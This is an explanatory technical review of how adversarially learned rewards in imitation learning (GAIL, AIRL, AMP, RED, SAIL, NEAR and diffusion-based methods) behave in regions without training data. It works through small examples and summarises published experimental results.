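# How adversarially learned rewards behave where there is no data

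## What an adversarial reward is, and what it says where there is no data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. At every step the program observes a state (the joint angles of a robot, a camera image, the text of a conversation so far), chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward over an episode. Somebody has to specify the reward, which is easy for chess, where a win can count as +1, but much harder for driving. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) gives this difficulty as the reason to learn from demonstrations instead, because people can often easily demonstrate good behaviour that is tedious or impossible to describe in a formula.

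The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action the expert took in each demonstrated state. Small mistakes lead the policy into states the expert never showed, where its predictions get worse. Adversarial imitation tries to avoid this by letting the policy practise in its environment and rewarding behaviour that a second network cannot tell apart from the expert's.

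That second network is the discriminator, a classifier whose output D is the estimated probability that a sample comes from the expert data and not from the policy. The idea comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two networks against each other, one that produces samples and one that estimates whether a sample is real. The first is trained to make the second err. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this approach to imitating behaviour. Its method is known as GAIL and has many variants. An adversarial reward is a reward computed from a discriminator that is trained against the policy receiving the reward.

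The discriminator trains only on expert behaviour and policy behaviour, but it produces an output for any input, including states and actions that appear rarely or never in either set. These states and actions form an uncovered region. Training does not determine the discriminator's output there, and because the policy is trained to seek high outputs, it may move into the region if the outputs there are high.

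### The GAIL loop

GAIL starts from a set of expert demonstrations, a policy network and a discriminator network with random weights. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record the state–action pairs it produces. These are the negatives, the samples that the discriminator learns to label "not expert".
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that D goes up on the expert's pairs and down on the negatives.
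3. Give every recorded pair a reward computed from the new D.
4. Adjust the policy slightly, so that actions followed by a high total of rewards become more likely. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization for this, a method that limits how far the policy can move in one step.
5. Start again with the new policy and fresh recordings.

The policy update adds up all the reward that follows an action, so a policy will pass through low-reward states to reach high-reward ones. The reward is also co-trained, meaning it keeps changing because the discriminator trains on the policy's new behaviour throughout. If engineers stop updating the discriminator and train a policy on the version they have, they are using a frozen reward. The difference between co-trained and frozen rewards matters a great deal where data are missing.

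Ho and Ermon tested the loop on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk, with demonstrations of about 50 state–action pairs each. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got past 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed about as many steps in the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts, and a policy trained for that long passes through many states that no demonstration contains.

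GAIL is partly meant to let the policy leave the demonstrated states. Ho and Ermon first considered a stricter method that would exactly match the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often the expert visits each state–action pair. They rejected it because, with limited demonstrations in a large environment, exact matching would keep the policy away from unseen pairs "simply due to lack of data". The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) likewise attributes GAIL's ability to cope with new states and recover from deviations to its practice in the environment. A reward that punished everything unfamiliar would therefore defeat part of GAIL's purpose.

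### What an ideal discriminator computes

Take a single state–action pair x. Write p_E(x) for how often the expert produces it and p_π(x) for how often the policy does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and policy samples, then training tries to make the following expression as large as possible at x:

p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D)

Its slope in D is p_E/D − p_π/(1 − D), which is zero at

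D* = p_E / (p_E + p_π).

Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives this ideal discriminator under two assumptions. The first is that the discriminator can take any value at each point, regardless of its values elsewhere, which no neural network can do. The second is that both densities are above zero everywhere. Without the second assumption, some points never come up in training and, according to the tutorial, "have undefined behavior".

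A network computes D by producing an unbounded number, the logit, and squeezing it into a probability. The logit equals log D − log(1 − D). For the ideal discriminator, this is log(p_E/p_π), the logarithm of the density ratio, so a logit of 0 means the expert and the policy produce x equally often, and a logit of 1.39 means the expert produces it four times as often.

The ideal output therefore compares how often x occurs in the expert's data and in the learner's, and doesn't measure whether x is good. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for language models, where a teacher model serves as the expert. The ideal score is the log ratio of x's frequency under the teacher to its frequency among the negatives the discriminator trains on, so changing the negatives changes the reward.

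Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, usefully split the construction of the reward in two: estimate the density ratio, then choose a function that turns the ratio into a reward. Three choices are common. With D as the probability of expert data, they are:

- **−log(1 − D)**, the reward in GAIL, which is always positive;
- **log D**, which is always negative;
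- **log D − log(1 − D)**, the logit itself, which can have either sign.

Ho and Ermon write the first of these as −log D in the GAIL paper, because they let D stand for the probability of *policy* data. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) use the logit as the reward in AIRL, their method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also give the discriminator a particular form, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The logit is then f − log π(a|s), and they hope to reuse f as a reward when the environment changes.

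The sign of the reward can bias a policy toward longer or shorter episodes. A reward that is always positive rewards every extra step, whatever happens in it, and one that is always negative penalizes every extra step. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) describes how, in tasks with a goal to reach, a policy trained with the positive reward −log(1 − D) can learn to circle the goal and keep collecting reward instead of finishing. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 policies to compare design choices, saw the same bias. Half of their ten tasks had episodes of varying length in which lasting longer went with doing better, and there −log(1 − D) often came out best and the negative reward log D worst. The advantage of the positive reward disappeared once they added a correction that removes the incentive to stretch or shorten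 episodes. With the correction, the logit did best on demonstrations from trained programs, and −log(1 − D) did best on demonstrations from people.

If training succeeds completely, the policy behaves exactly like the expert and the density ratio is 1. Published descriptions of this end state agree about the states and actions the expert visits but disagree about the rest. Fu and colleagues write that GAIL's discriminator then outputs 0.5 for all states and actions, and they give this as a reason it makes a poor reward to keep. Wang and colleagues write that the reward becomes an indicator of where the expert goes, which would mean a constant inside that area and zero outside it. The formula gives 0/(0 + 0) outside that area, so neither 0.5 nor zero follows from it.

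### Four rooms, one of them never visited

Suppose a cleaning robot can be in one of four rooms, and the discriminator's only input is the robot's current room. The expert spends 80 per cent of its time in the kitchen and 20 per cent in the hall. Early in training, the policy spends 20 per cent of its time in the kitchen, 50 per cent in the hall and 30 per cent in the bathroom. Neither has ever been in the cellar.

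| Room | Expert | Policy | Ideal D | −log(1 − D) | log D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Hall | 20% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.34 | −1.25 | −0.92 |
| Bathroom | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Cellar | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

*Generative Adversarial Network for Probabilistic Forecast of Random Dynamical System* (2021) works out the discriminator for each cell in the same way, as D = 1/(1 + Q/P), where P and Q are the shares of real and generated samples in the cell. The score therefore depends on how often the policy visits a place relative to the expert. The expert visits the hall, but the policy visits it more often, so the hall scores badly until the policy goes there less.

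The demonstrations contain neither the bathroom nor the cellar, but the policy has been in the bathroom. The training data therefore contain bathroom samples with the label "not expert", and training pushes D towards 0 there. Neither the demonstrations nor the policy's samples include the cellar, so it contributes 0 × log D + 0 × log(1 − D) to the objective, which is zero for every D between 0 and 1. With the ideal values in the other rooms, the discriminator's total loss is 0.92 whether D in the cellar is 0.01 or 0.99, so the loss that gradient descent minimises does not favour either value.

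The value of D in the cellar does affect the policy. At D = 0.99, the cellar's reward under −log(1 − D) is 4.6, against 1.61 for the kitchen, and the cellar also has the highest reward of any room under log D and under the logit. At D = 0.01, the cellar is worth avoiding. A reward trained alongside the policy corrects itself, but only after the policy has spent time in the cellar, because those visits supply negative examples and make the ideal D there 0. A frozen reward is never corrected.

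### When the exact answer misleads

Undefined values are not the only source of trouble. Suppose that the discriminator looks at the speed of a running robot. The expert's speed follows a normal distribution around 5 metres per second and the policy's a normal distribution around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Both densities are above zero at every speed, so the ideal discriminator has a definite value everywhere. The constants cancel and the ideal logit is

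(x − 3)²/2 − (x − 5)²/2 = 2x − 8.

The logit is 2 at the expert's typical 5 m/s and 10 at 9 m/s. The expert exceeds 9 m/s about once in 32,000 samples and the policy about once in a billion, so an ordinary data set doesn't cover those speeds. The logit of 10 is still correct, because a sample at 9 m/s is about 22,000 times as likely to come from the expert as from the policy. But the logit only measures which source is more likely, while the policy is trained as if it measured how good the running is. If the reward were frozen and the policy fully trained on it, the policy would run as fast as its motors allow.

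If the policy then moves to 9 m/s, again with a standard deviation of 1, and we retrain the discriminator on the new behaviour, the ideal logit becomes −4x + 28. The speed of 9 m/s now correctly scores −8. But 3 m/s, which the policy was right to move away from, scores 16, twice as much as the expert's own speed, and standing still scores 28, because the discriminator no longer has any examples of running too slowly. If the policy follows this reward as far as it followed the last one, it overshoots in the other direction.

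| Negatives come from | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slow policy (around 3) | −2 | 2 | 10 |
| The fast policy (around 9) | 16 | 8 | −8 |
| Half from each | −1.3 | 2.7 | −7.3 |

Drawing half of the negatives from each speed gives a far more sensible reward, low on both sides and higher in the middle. It peaks at about 5.9 m/s rather than 5 because the fast negatives are further from the expert than the slow ones, which leaves a wider gap on the fast side. Ma and colleagues use a similar mixture when they store old negatives for training language models. The remedy looks somewhat better in this example than it would on a robot with dozens of joints, which can go wrong in many more directions. Here the speed can only be too low or too high, and two batches of negatives cover both errors.

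The size of the policy's steps also matters. For a policy with average speed m, the ideal logit is (5 − m)(x − (5 + m)/2), so its slope is the gap between the policy's average speed and the expert's. At m = 3, the slope is 2 and the score at 9 m/s is 10. At m = 4.5, the slope is 0.5 and that score is about 2. At m = 5, the reward is flat. A policy that takes small steps, with the discriminator updated as it moves, therefore slows down as it approaches the expert and never reaches 9 m/s. The policy overshoots when it moves far between discriminator updates or when the discriminator stops updating. GAIL's limit on step size helps prevent this, as well as protecting against noise.

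The choice of reward function determines how much the policy gains by moving to the uncovered speed. Going from 5 to 9 m/s raises the logit by 8 and −log(1 − D) by nearly as much, from 2.1 to 10. It raises log D by only 0.13, since log D can never exceed zero. A fourth function, from a method called FAIRL, heavily penalizes the uncovered speed. Its reward is minus the logit times e to the power of the logit, which peaks at 3.5 m/s, just beyond the policy's present speed, and falls to about −220,000 at 9 m/s. Chirra and colleagues describe the effect as a reward for visiting a place slightly more often than the expert does, with steep penalties where the expert dominates. In the comparison by Orsini and colleagues, FAIRL did much worse than the others in the first round of experiments, and they suspect the cause is the very large numbers that the exponential can produce.

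### What a neural network puts in the gap

A discriminator network assigns a reward even where it has no data, and that reward depends on weights fitted to data from elsewhere. Even an untrained discriminator produces rewards. When Orsini and colleagues started from a behavioural clone instead of a random policy, the good starting policy usually deteriorated quickly. They attribute this to updates from two networks that still had random weights, the discriminator and the critic, which estimates future reward. The experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

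There are two well-known accounts of how trained networks extrapolate, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a large family of classifiers gives arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. If almost any input is scaled up by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region the class scores change at constant rates, so the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. The proof requires only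 that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

For a discriminator, which has only two classes, this means that the logit goes to plus or minus infinity along almost every line outwards. The theorem does not determine the sign. A network that had fitted the slow robot perfectly would continue the line 2x − 8 forever, while one whose outermost linear piece sloped the other way would treat all high speeds as certain failures.

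Hein and colleagues also multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until an ordinarily trained classifier was 99.9 per cent sure of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on two collections of small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. The scaled images are no longer valid pictures, since pixels have a maximum brightness, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to a bounded domain. The theorem also does not cover every network. The discriminators in the original GAIL experiments used tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, so their logits could not grow without limit, though they could still level off at a high value in the wrong region.

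By contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a model's outputs moved closer to a single constant as its inputs became less like the training data. They trained image and text models on eight data sets with three different loss functions, then tested them on blurred or noisy photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by other customers. The constant was roughly the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that is the share of each label in the training data. They explain that unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the learned weights, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output is determined by the fixed bias terms, which are close to the best constant.

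If a discriminator behaved in this way, then with equal numbers of expert and policy samples the constant would be D = 0.5, or a logit of 0. This neutral score may often be harmless, but it does not keep the policy away from places where there is no data. If the cellar gets D = 0.5, it scores above the bathroom and also above the hall, where the expert spends a fifth of its time. A policy that has trouble getting into the kitchen would then get more reward by trying the cellar. Early in training, most of what the policy does scores below zero, so a score of zero for the unknown encourages the policy to explore.

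Kang and colleagues show something related with a classifier that can abstain. It earned 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a model to predict these rewards. As images became stranger, its predictions drifted towards the average rewards, which were −3.5 for naming any of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. Whether the drift is safe depends on which action the constant predictions favour, and GAIL's loss was not chosen with that in mind.

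The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover largely different inputs. Hein and colleagues follow an input arbitrarily far from the data, while Kang and colleagues study images and text that stay within the usual range of pixels and words. Where the two overlap, the results partly agree. The average confidence of Hein and colleagues' digit classifier fell from 0.99 on real digits to 0.46 on plain noise images, but that of a classifier of small photographs fell only from 0.95 to 0.83. A reasonable guess is that the runaway logit matters more for discriminators that read speeds and positions, which can go well outside the range of the data, and the drift to a constant matters more for those that read pictures or text. Neither study tested an adversarially trained discriminator, and Kang and colleagues list imitation learning among the things still to examine.

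Both studies report the same exception, and it is the most important case for a reward. Searching for inputs that produce a confident answer succeeds. Kang and colleagues altered digit images in the direction that most misled the classifier. The outputs moved away from the constant, and the internal signals were stronger than for normal digits. Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of noise images and reached an average confidence of 1.00 on all four data sets. Extra training to give low confidence on random noise brought confidence on that noise down to chance level, but the search still reached 0.99 on the photographs. That figure fell to 0.11 only when the training used noise found by such a search.

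Reinforcement learning also searches for inputs that the discriminator scores highly, but the search is more constrained because a policy cannot set pixels one at a time. It can reach only the states that its actions and the environment's physics allow. A policy will therefore probably find worse errors than the discriminator makes on average on strange inputs, but milder ones than an unrestricted search would find.

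### Four questions that are easy to run together

The claim that a reward is unreliable outside its data can mean several things, and a system may have one of these problems without the others. It helps to ask separately whether a region lacks data, whether the policy reaches it, whether the reward there is too high, and whether the resulting behaviour is unsafe.

A region can be covered by data even if it never appears in the demonstrations. The demonstrations never show the bathroom, but training still fixes its score because the policy supplies negatives there. If a discriminator rates the bathroom highly, the cause is a poor fit, not missing data. Coverage is seldom as clear-cut for real states as for rooms. Almost every camera image is new in its exact pixels, so coverage depends on whether there are samples near enough to settle the score. *Generative Adversarial Network for Probabilistic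 Forecast of Random Dynamical System* points out that the discriminator's value depends on how many samples lie around a point, and that the number needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues note that GAIL can succeed with as few as 200 state–action pairs from the expert. With so few, most of any large environment is thinly covered at best.

Whether the policy gets there depends on the environment, how much the policy explores and the shape of the reward along the way. GAIL updates its policy only from rewards on pairs that the policy has produced, so even a high peak has no effect if it is isolated and no run has reached it. A slope such as 2x − 8 leads the policy from 3 m/s to 9 m/s through speeds that it already reaches occasionally, each with a slightly higher reward than the last. The consequences of getting there also depend on the kind of reward, because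 a co-trained discriminator receives the new behaviour as negatives and a frozen one does not.

A learned reward is too high only relative to the rewards for other behavior. In episodes of fixed length, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the score of 10 at 9 m/s is a problem only because 5 m/s scores 2. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy collects a high learned reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Rewards that are too low are also common, and they usually hurt performance. Wang and colleagues describe a discriminator that separates a poor policy from the expert with near certainty and then gives almost no reward for anything the policy does, which slows learning badly. This is one reason many implementations add a gradient penalty, a training term that discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output.

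The last question cannot be answered from the reward. Unsafe behaviour causes harm in the task itself, such as a collision, whereas much reward hacking is only poor or odd. A robot that runs at 9 m/s is a bad imitation on an empty track and dangerous in a corridor full of people, but the logit is the same in both cases. A cleaning robot in the cellar may only be wasting its battery, or it may have risked harm by going down the stairs to get there. Harm can also occur where the answers to the other three questions are all no, for instance if the demonstrations include reckless driving and the policy copies it faithfully. Test scores often hide the difference between unsafe and merely poor behaviour. In the simulated walking tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, a robot that falls over ends its episode early and so loses points, just as a robot that walks too slowly does.

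## Small tasks in which the learned reward can be plotted

In a task with one or two dimensions, researchers can plot the learned reward at every point and compare it with what it should be. They can't do this for a walking robot, whose reward depends on dozens of measurements at once. Two papers plotted adversarial rewards in such small tasks, and both then proposed rewards that need no negative examples.

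### Choosing the sign of a number

*Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) uses a task in which the environment draws a random number s between −1 and 1, the policy outputs +1 or −1, and the true reward is s times that output. The expert therefore always outputs the sign of s. With 5, 10, 50 or 100 expert samples, GAIL's policy converged to the expert's in every case. But the plotted reward was arbitrary in part of the space, because the discriminator had many more parameters than the task needs and gradually overfitted its training data.

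Both results can hold because few errors in the reward matter here. The answer doesn't affect the next number, so the policy's choices cannot lead it to numbers where the reward is too high. For each s, it matters only which of the two answers scores higher, so an error that shifts both scores equally has no effect.

An ideal discriminator would rank the two answers correctly. The expert and the policy are given the same numbers, so the density ratio for an answer is the expert's probability of giving it divided by the policy's. If the policy guesses at random, the ideal D is 0.67 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. An overfitted discriminator can memorise five expert samples and label everything else "not expert", including right answers. The region away from those five samples is not strictly uncovered, because the policy supplies negatives across the whole range of s and only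 expert data are missing.

Co-training probably limits the damage too, because any wrong answer the policy starts giving becomes a negative example. The overfitting sets in gradually, so the policy may already be right by the time it matters, and Wang and colleagues suggest that stopping early may be necessary to prevent a collapse. Small errors also barely lower the score. A policy that is wrong for every s within 0.1 of zero still averages 0.49, against the expert's 0.50.

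Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) did worse on the same task. It replaces the discriminator with a statistical distance between the expert's samples and the policy's. Its reward was intermittently wrong, and its policy oscillated and ended with a lower score, especially when expert data were sparse. Removing the discriminator therefore doesn't help much if the reward still comes from comparing two small, noisy samples.

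### The L-shaped maze

In a maze, by contrast, actions determine where the policy goes next. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) used a two-dimensional maze in which an agent started near the top and had to reach a goal at the bottom right. The expert always followed an L-shaped corridor instead of going straight to the goal. The environment gave no reward, so the learned reward had to make the agent follow the same path.

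For comparison they trained Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP). *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for animated characters in a physics simulator. Its discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input, without actions, because recordings of human movement don't include muscle forces. Users normally add the discriminator's reward to a task reward, such as one for reaching a target.

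Diwan and colleagues picked one position in the maze and plotted the reward for every position the agent could reach from it. AMP's reward changed from one training epoch to the next, as the discriminator lowered its output wherever the policy had recently been. Their own reward, an energy learned from the expert data alone, stayed the same because they had frozen it before training the policy.

The picture shows that the adversarial reward changes, but not that the changes do harm, since a co-trained reward has to change to correct itself. Diwan and colleagues' measurements on a simulated walking humanoid are more informative. They added increasing amounts of noise to expert motions and recorded the output of AMP's discriminator. On average the output fell with distance from the data, as it should. But at any given distance the spread was large compared with the average, so a motion far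 from the data could still score well. They also paused the policy after 2, 5 and 10 million training samples and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy then varied widely, though less for policies that had trained longer. They nevertheless call it an open question why adversarial methods work about as well as their own.

### Rewards from expert data alone

Both papers reward behavior for being close to what the expert does, rather than for being more typical of the expert than of the policy. In the earlier running robot example, the expert runs at around 5 m/s and the policy at around 3 m/s. The logarithm of the expert's density peaks at 5 m/s whatever the policy does, while the adversarial logit keeps rising past that speed. In the table, a constant is added to the log density so that its peak is zero.

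| Reward | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, with the slow policy as negatives | −2 | 2 | 10 |
| Log density of the expert's speeds | −2 | 0 | −8 |
| The same after adding noise with standard deviation 3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

This reward also has a drawback, because a policy that fully maximises the log density always runs at exactly 5 m/s, while the expert's speed varies. An adversarial reward goes flat once the policy matches the expert, so it gives the policy no incentive to remove that variation.

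**Random Expert Distillation (RED)** estimates the expert's support, meaning the set of state–action pairs that the expert produces. The ideal reward would be 1 inside this set and 0 outside. With continuous actions, however, random exploration would almost never find the 1s, so RED uses a graded score:

1. Create a target network f with random weights and never train it. It turns each state–action pair into a list of K numbers.
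2. Train a second network, the predictor g, to reproduce the target's output on the expert's pairs. Its error is L(s, a) = ‖g(s, a) − f(s, a)‖².
3. Freeze both networks and set the reward to r(s, a) = exp(−σ₁L(s, a)), with σ₁ chosen so that most expert pairs score close to 1.
4. Train the policy on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The predictor was trained only on expert pairs, so its error should be larger elsewhere, which brings the reward towards 0. This isn't guaranteed, because a predictor that copied the target perfectly would give a reward of 1 everywhere, and the two networks' outputs can also match by chance at a point far from the data. Using K outputs makes a chance match less likely. An older version of the idea, based on kernel functions, comes with a proof that the estimated set approaches the true one as data accumulate. The neural version has no such guarantee,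 but Wang and colleagues found that gradient descent did not produce a perfect copy in practice.

They also tried an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and used its reconstruction error in place of L. On the sign task, both versions recovered the true reward almost perfectly and led to the expert policy faster than GAIL did. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning*, later reintroduced negative examples by training the auto-encoder to reconstruct expert pairs well and the policy's pairs badly. The reward is 1/(1 + error). They argue that a discriminator can reject a cart moving at 1.9 when the expert's cart moves at 2, whereas a squared error of 0.01 barely lowers their reward. Averaged over their tasks, the method did 8.9 per cent better than DAC, a more sample-efficient relative of GAIL, when the policy received the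 state directly, and 15.7 per cent better when it received images.

**Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)** creates training examples outside the expert data by adding noise to them. Its energy is high near expert data and low far away:

1. Choose 50 noise sizes σ, from 20 down to 0.01, each about 14 per cent smaller than the one before.
2. Take an expert transition x, meaning a state and the one that follows it. Pick a noise size at random and add Gaussian noise of that size to get x′.
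3. Adjust the energy network e so that its gradient at x′ comes closer to (x − x′)/σ², an arrow from the noisy transition back to the clean one.
4. Repeat this about 100,000 times and freeze the network.
5. Train the policy on the energy of its own transitions. Start with σ = 20, move to the next smaller size when the average return has risen by a set percentage, and move back if it falls by as much.

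Step 3 is called denoising score matching. Many clean transitions can lead to the same noisy one, so the network learns the average arrow, which is the gradient of the noised data's log density, known as the score. Large noise provides training examples far from the data, where small noise provides none, but it blurs the detail, as the last row of the speed table shows. The schedule is meant to lead the policy from the blurred reward at large noise to the sharp one at small noise.

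### Results on larger tasks

RED did well on simulated robots when it had complete demonstrations. Wang and colleagues gave each method four expert runs per task. RED roughly matched GAIL on the one-legged Hopper, and its results varied much less than GAIL's on the two-legged Walker. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a behavioural clone, while GAIL could start from a random policy. The researchers suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages exploration.

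The same group found the weakness a year later, in the paper on Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning (SAIL). Wang and colleagues kept only every twentieth state–action pair, which left 200 pairs from four runs. RED's scores collapsed on most tasks, probably because good behaviour between the remaining samples now looked unfamiliar. SAIL multiplies the two signals:

r = r_RED × D

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so their product is small where the expert data give no support, even if D is high. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them did noticeably worse in preliminary tests. In the table, the GAIL results on thinned data use the same bounded reward D, so the last two columns differ only in the support estimate.

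| Task | RED, full data | GAIL, full data | RED, thinned | GAIL, thinned | SAIL, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 | 3,614 | 1,057 | 3,811 | 3,812 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,072 | 4,516 | −0.2 | 4,510 | 4,632 |
| Walker | 4,481 | 4,878 | 2,373 | 5,388 | 5,439 |
| Ant | 3,553 | 3,187 | 1,006 | 3,413 | 4,176 |

The gains over GAIL are small except on Ant, and the thinned-data figures come from the best of five training runs. The humanoid results show the difference between poor and unsafe behaviour. GAIL averaged 10,133 (standard deviation 1,859) and SAIL 10,590 (standard deviation 52), but GAIL's policy occasionally crashed, which Wang and colleagues note could be dangerous on a real machine. RED never crashed, but it averaged only 6,012 because it had learned a worse gait.

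SAIL also reduced the policy's tendency to hover near a goal to collect reward. In a lunar landing task with ten human demonstrations, Wang and colleagues stopped the simulator from ending an episode after a crash, which removed a hint about the right behaviour. With this change, GAIL's score with the usual logarithmic reward fell from 258 to 170, while SAIL's went from 263 to 257. SAIL's policy still alternated between hovering and landing during training, so the support estimate only partly solved the problem.

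A driving test in the RED paper produced a larger gap. The policies learned from one human demonstration on a straight track with obstacles, and Wang and colleagues measured how far each car drove without a collision. The expert completed the track and scored 7,485. RED averaged 4,825, GMMIL 2,024, behavioural cloning 1,033 and GAIL 795. RED's reward was close to zero in collisions and near-collisions because those states were unlike the demonstration. GAIL's policy often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator changed. But the comparison favours RED, because only RED and its auto-encoder version had an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrated states. RED's average was also below the score for completing the track, so some of its runs crashed. A reward for familiarity would also give a harmless but unfamiliar road the same low score as a collision.

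Despite its advantage in the plots, NEAR did not clearly outperform AMP. Diwan and colleagues trained humanoids on six kinds of motion, with five runs each. On walking, both methods had an average body-position error of 0.51 metres. On running, NEAR's error was 0.62 and AMP's 0.65. AMP had the lower error on the other four motions. The gap was widest for a stiff "mummy" walk with one demonstration clip, where NEAR's error was 0.66 and AMP's 0.41. NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely than AMP on four of the six motions. Diwan and colleagues attribute NEAR's poor single-clip results to the difficulty of estimating a whole distribution from so little data, whereas AMP only has to separate two sets. AMP's discriminator was regularised with a gradient penalty in these tests.

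### Where the noise does not reach

NEAR also has a region without training data, because its energy is trained only where noised expert data fall. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the energy is ill-defined outside the noised region. They prove that it is smooth inside that region and recommend making the largest noise wide enough to cover the worst policy's behaviour. Users have to choose this width for each data set.

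They also report that switching to a smaller noise size can leave part of the policy's behaviour outside the new region, and they cite drops in the return after such switches. The scaling of the energy could also cause these drops. Their network computes one energy and divides it by σ, so a switch multiplies every transition's energy by the same factor and cannot change which of two transitions scores higher. If the energies are negative, this scaling alone lowers the return. It may also explain why gradual switching made no significant difference on walking and running, though it cut the error on a one-legged crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94 metres.

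### Diffusion models as rewards

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise much as NEAR's network does. A method that uses one can still rely on a comparison with negatives. *SD2AIL* (2025), for example, uses a diffusion model as its discriminator and trains it against the policy. Its D is the average of exp(−error) over the noise levels, where the error measures how badly the model predicts the added noise. A motion that the model cannot denoise therefore scores close to 0.

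DRAIL, another such method, uses a different formula, which *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts to a robot. The model denoises a motion once with the label "policy" and once with the label "expert", and the difference between the two errors determines D. According to the paper, DRAIL overfits less to demonstrations than an ordinary discriminator does. But far from both data sets, both errors may be large, and the formula doesn't determine which is larger, so the old problem could return.

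*Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) replaced the discriminator with score matching, which is a regression and needs no adversarial training. A theorem in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) shows that if the expert acts optimally in a certain randomised sense, the score of its policy is proportional to the gradient of the expert's expected future reward with respect to the action. The score therefore shows how to improve an action in a given state, but not which states are worth reaching, because it leaves open an amount that depends only on the state.

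Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, built a frozen reward for animated characters from this idea. They train a diffusion model on ten-frame clips of human motion. When a policy later produces a clip, they add known noise ε to it, let the model predict the noise as ε̂, and compute

r = exp(−w‖ε̂ − ε‖²),

where w sets how quickly the reward falls. They average the error over three noise levels. NEAR feeds the policy's motion to its network unchanged, but SMP adds noise first, which makes a strange motion look more like the noisy clips the model trained on. At high noise the prediction is more reliable but less detailed, hence the three levels.

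Their experiments also tested a discriminator that received no fresh negatives. They trained AMP normally, froze its discriminator and used it to train a new policy on the same task. Across twelve walking styles, a separate classifier recognised the intended style in 96 per cent of the motion from ordinary AMP and from SMP, but in only 21 per cent with the frozen discriminator. For a walk with the arms spread like an aeroplane's wings, the new policy reached its targets as well as before but never showed the style. The discriminator's accuracy fell during training, which Mu and colleagues take as a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors. This is reward hacking, though it produced unnatural movement rather than harm.

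Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, found the same on a simulated humanoid robot, with a discriminator taken from a different task. They measured how far the robot's motion was from human data, in units of the ordinary distance between two samples of that data. When the robot had to run to a goal, the results were:

| Source of the style reward | Distance from human motion |
|---|---|
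| AMP, co-trained | 1.91 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.42 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.84 |
| None | 233 |
| AMP, frozen | 316 |

The frozen discriminator was on average worse than no style reward, although its results varied widely between runs. The co-trained discriminator stayed closest to the data, ahead of both newer methods. Training against fresh negatives therefore still has an advantage when a reward has to work for only one policy.

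FMP's own reward blends the robot's recent motion with noise, uses a frozen generative model to turn the blend into a natural motion, and rewards the robot for staying close to the result. This let Cheng and colleagues test directly how well such a model corrects motions absent from the human data. The correction removed almost all jitter, but exaggerated and falling motions stayed further from the human data. This is because the model was trained on random noise, which resembles jitter but almost never produces the coordinated whole-body movement of a fall. Adding more noise corrected falls better but discarded more of the robot's actual motion.

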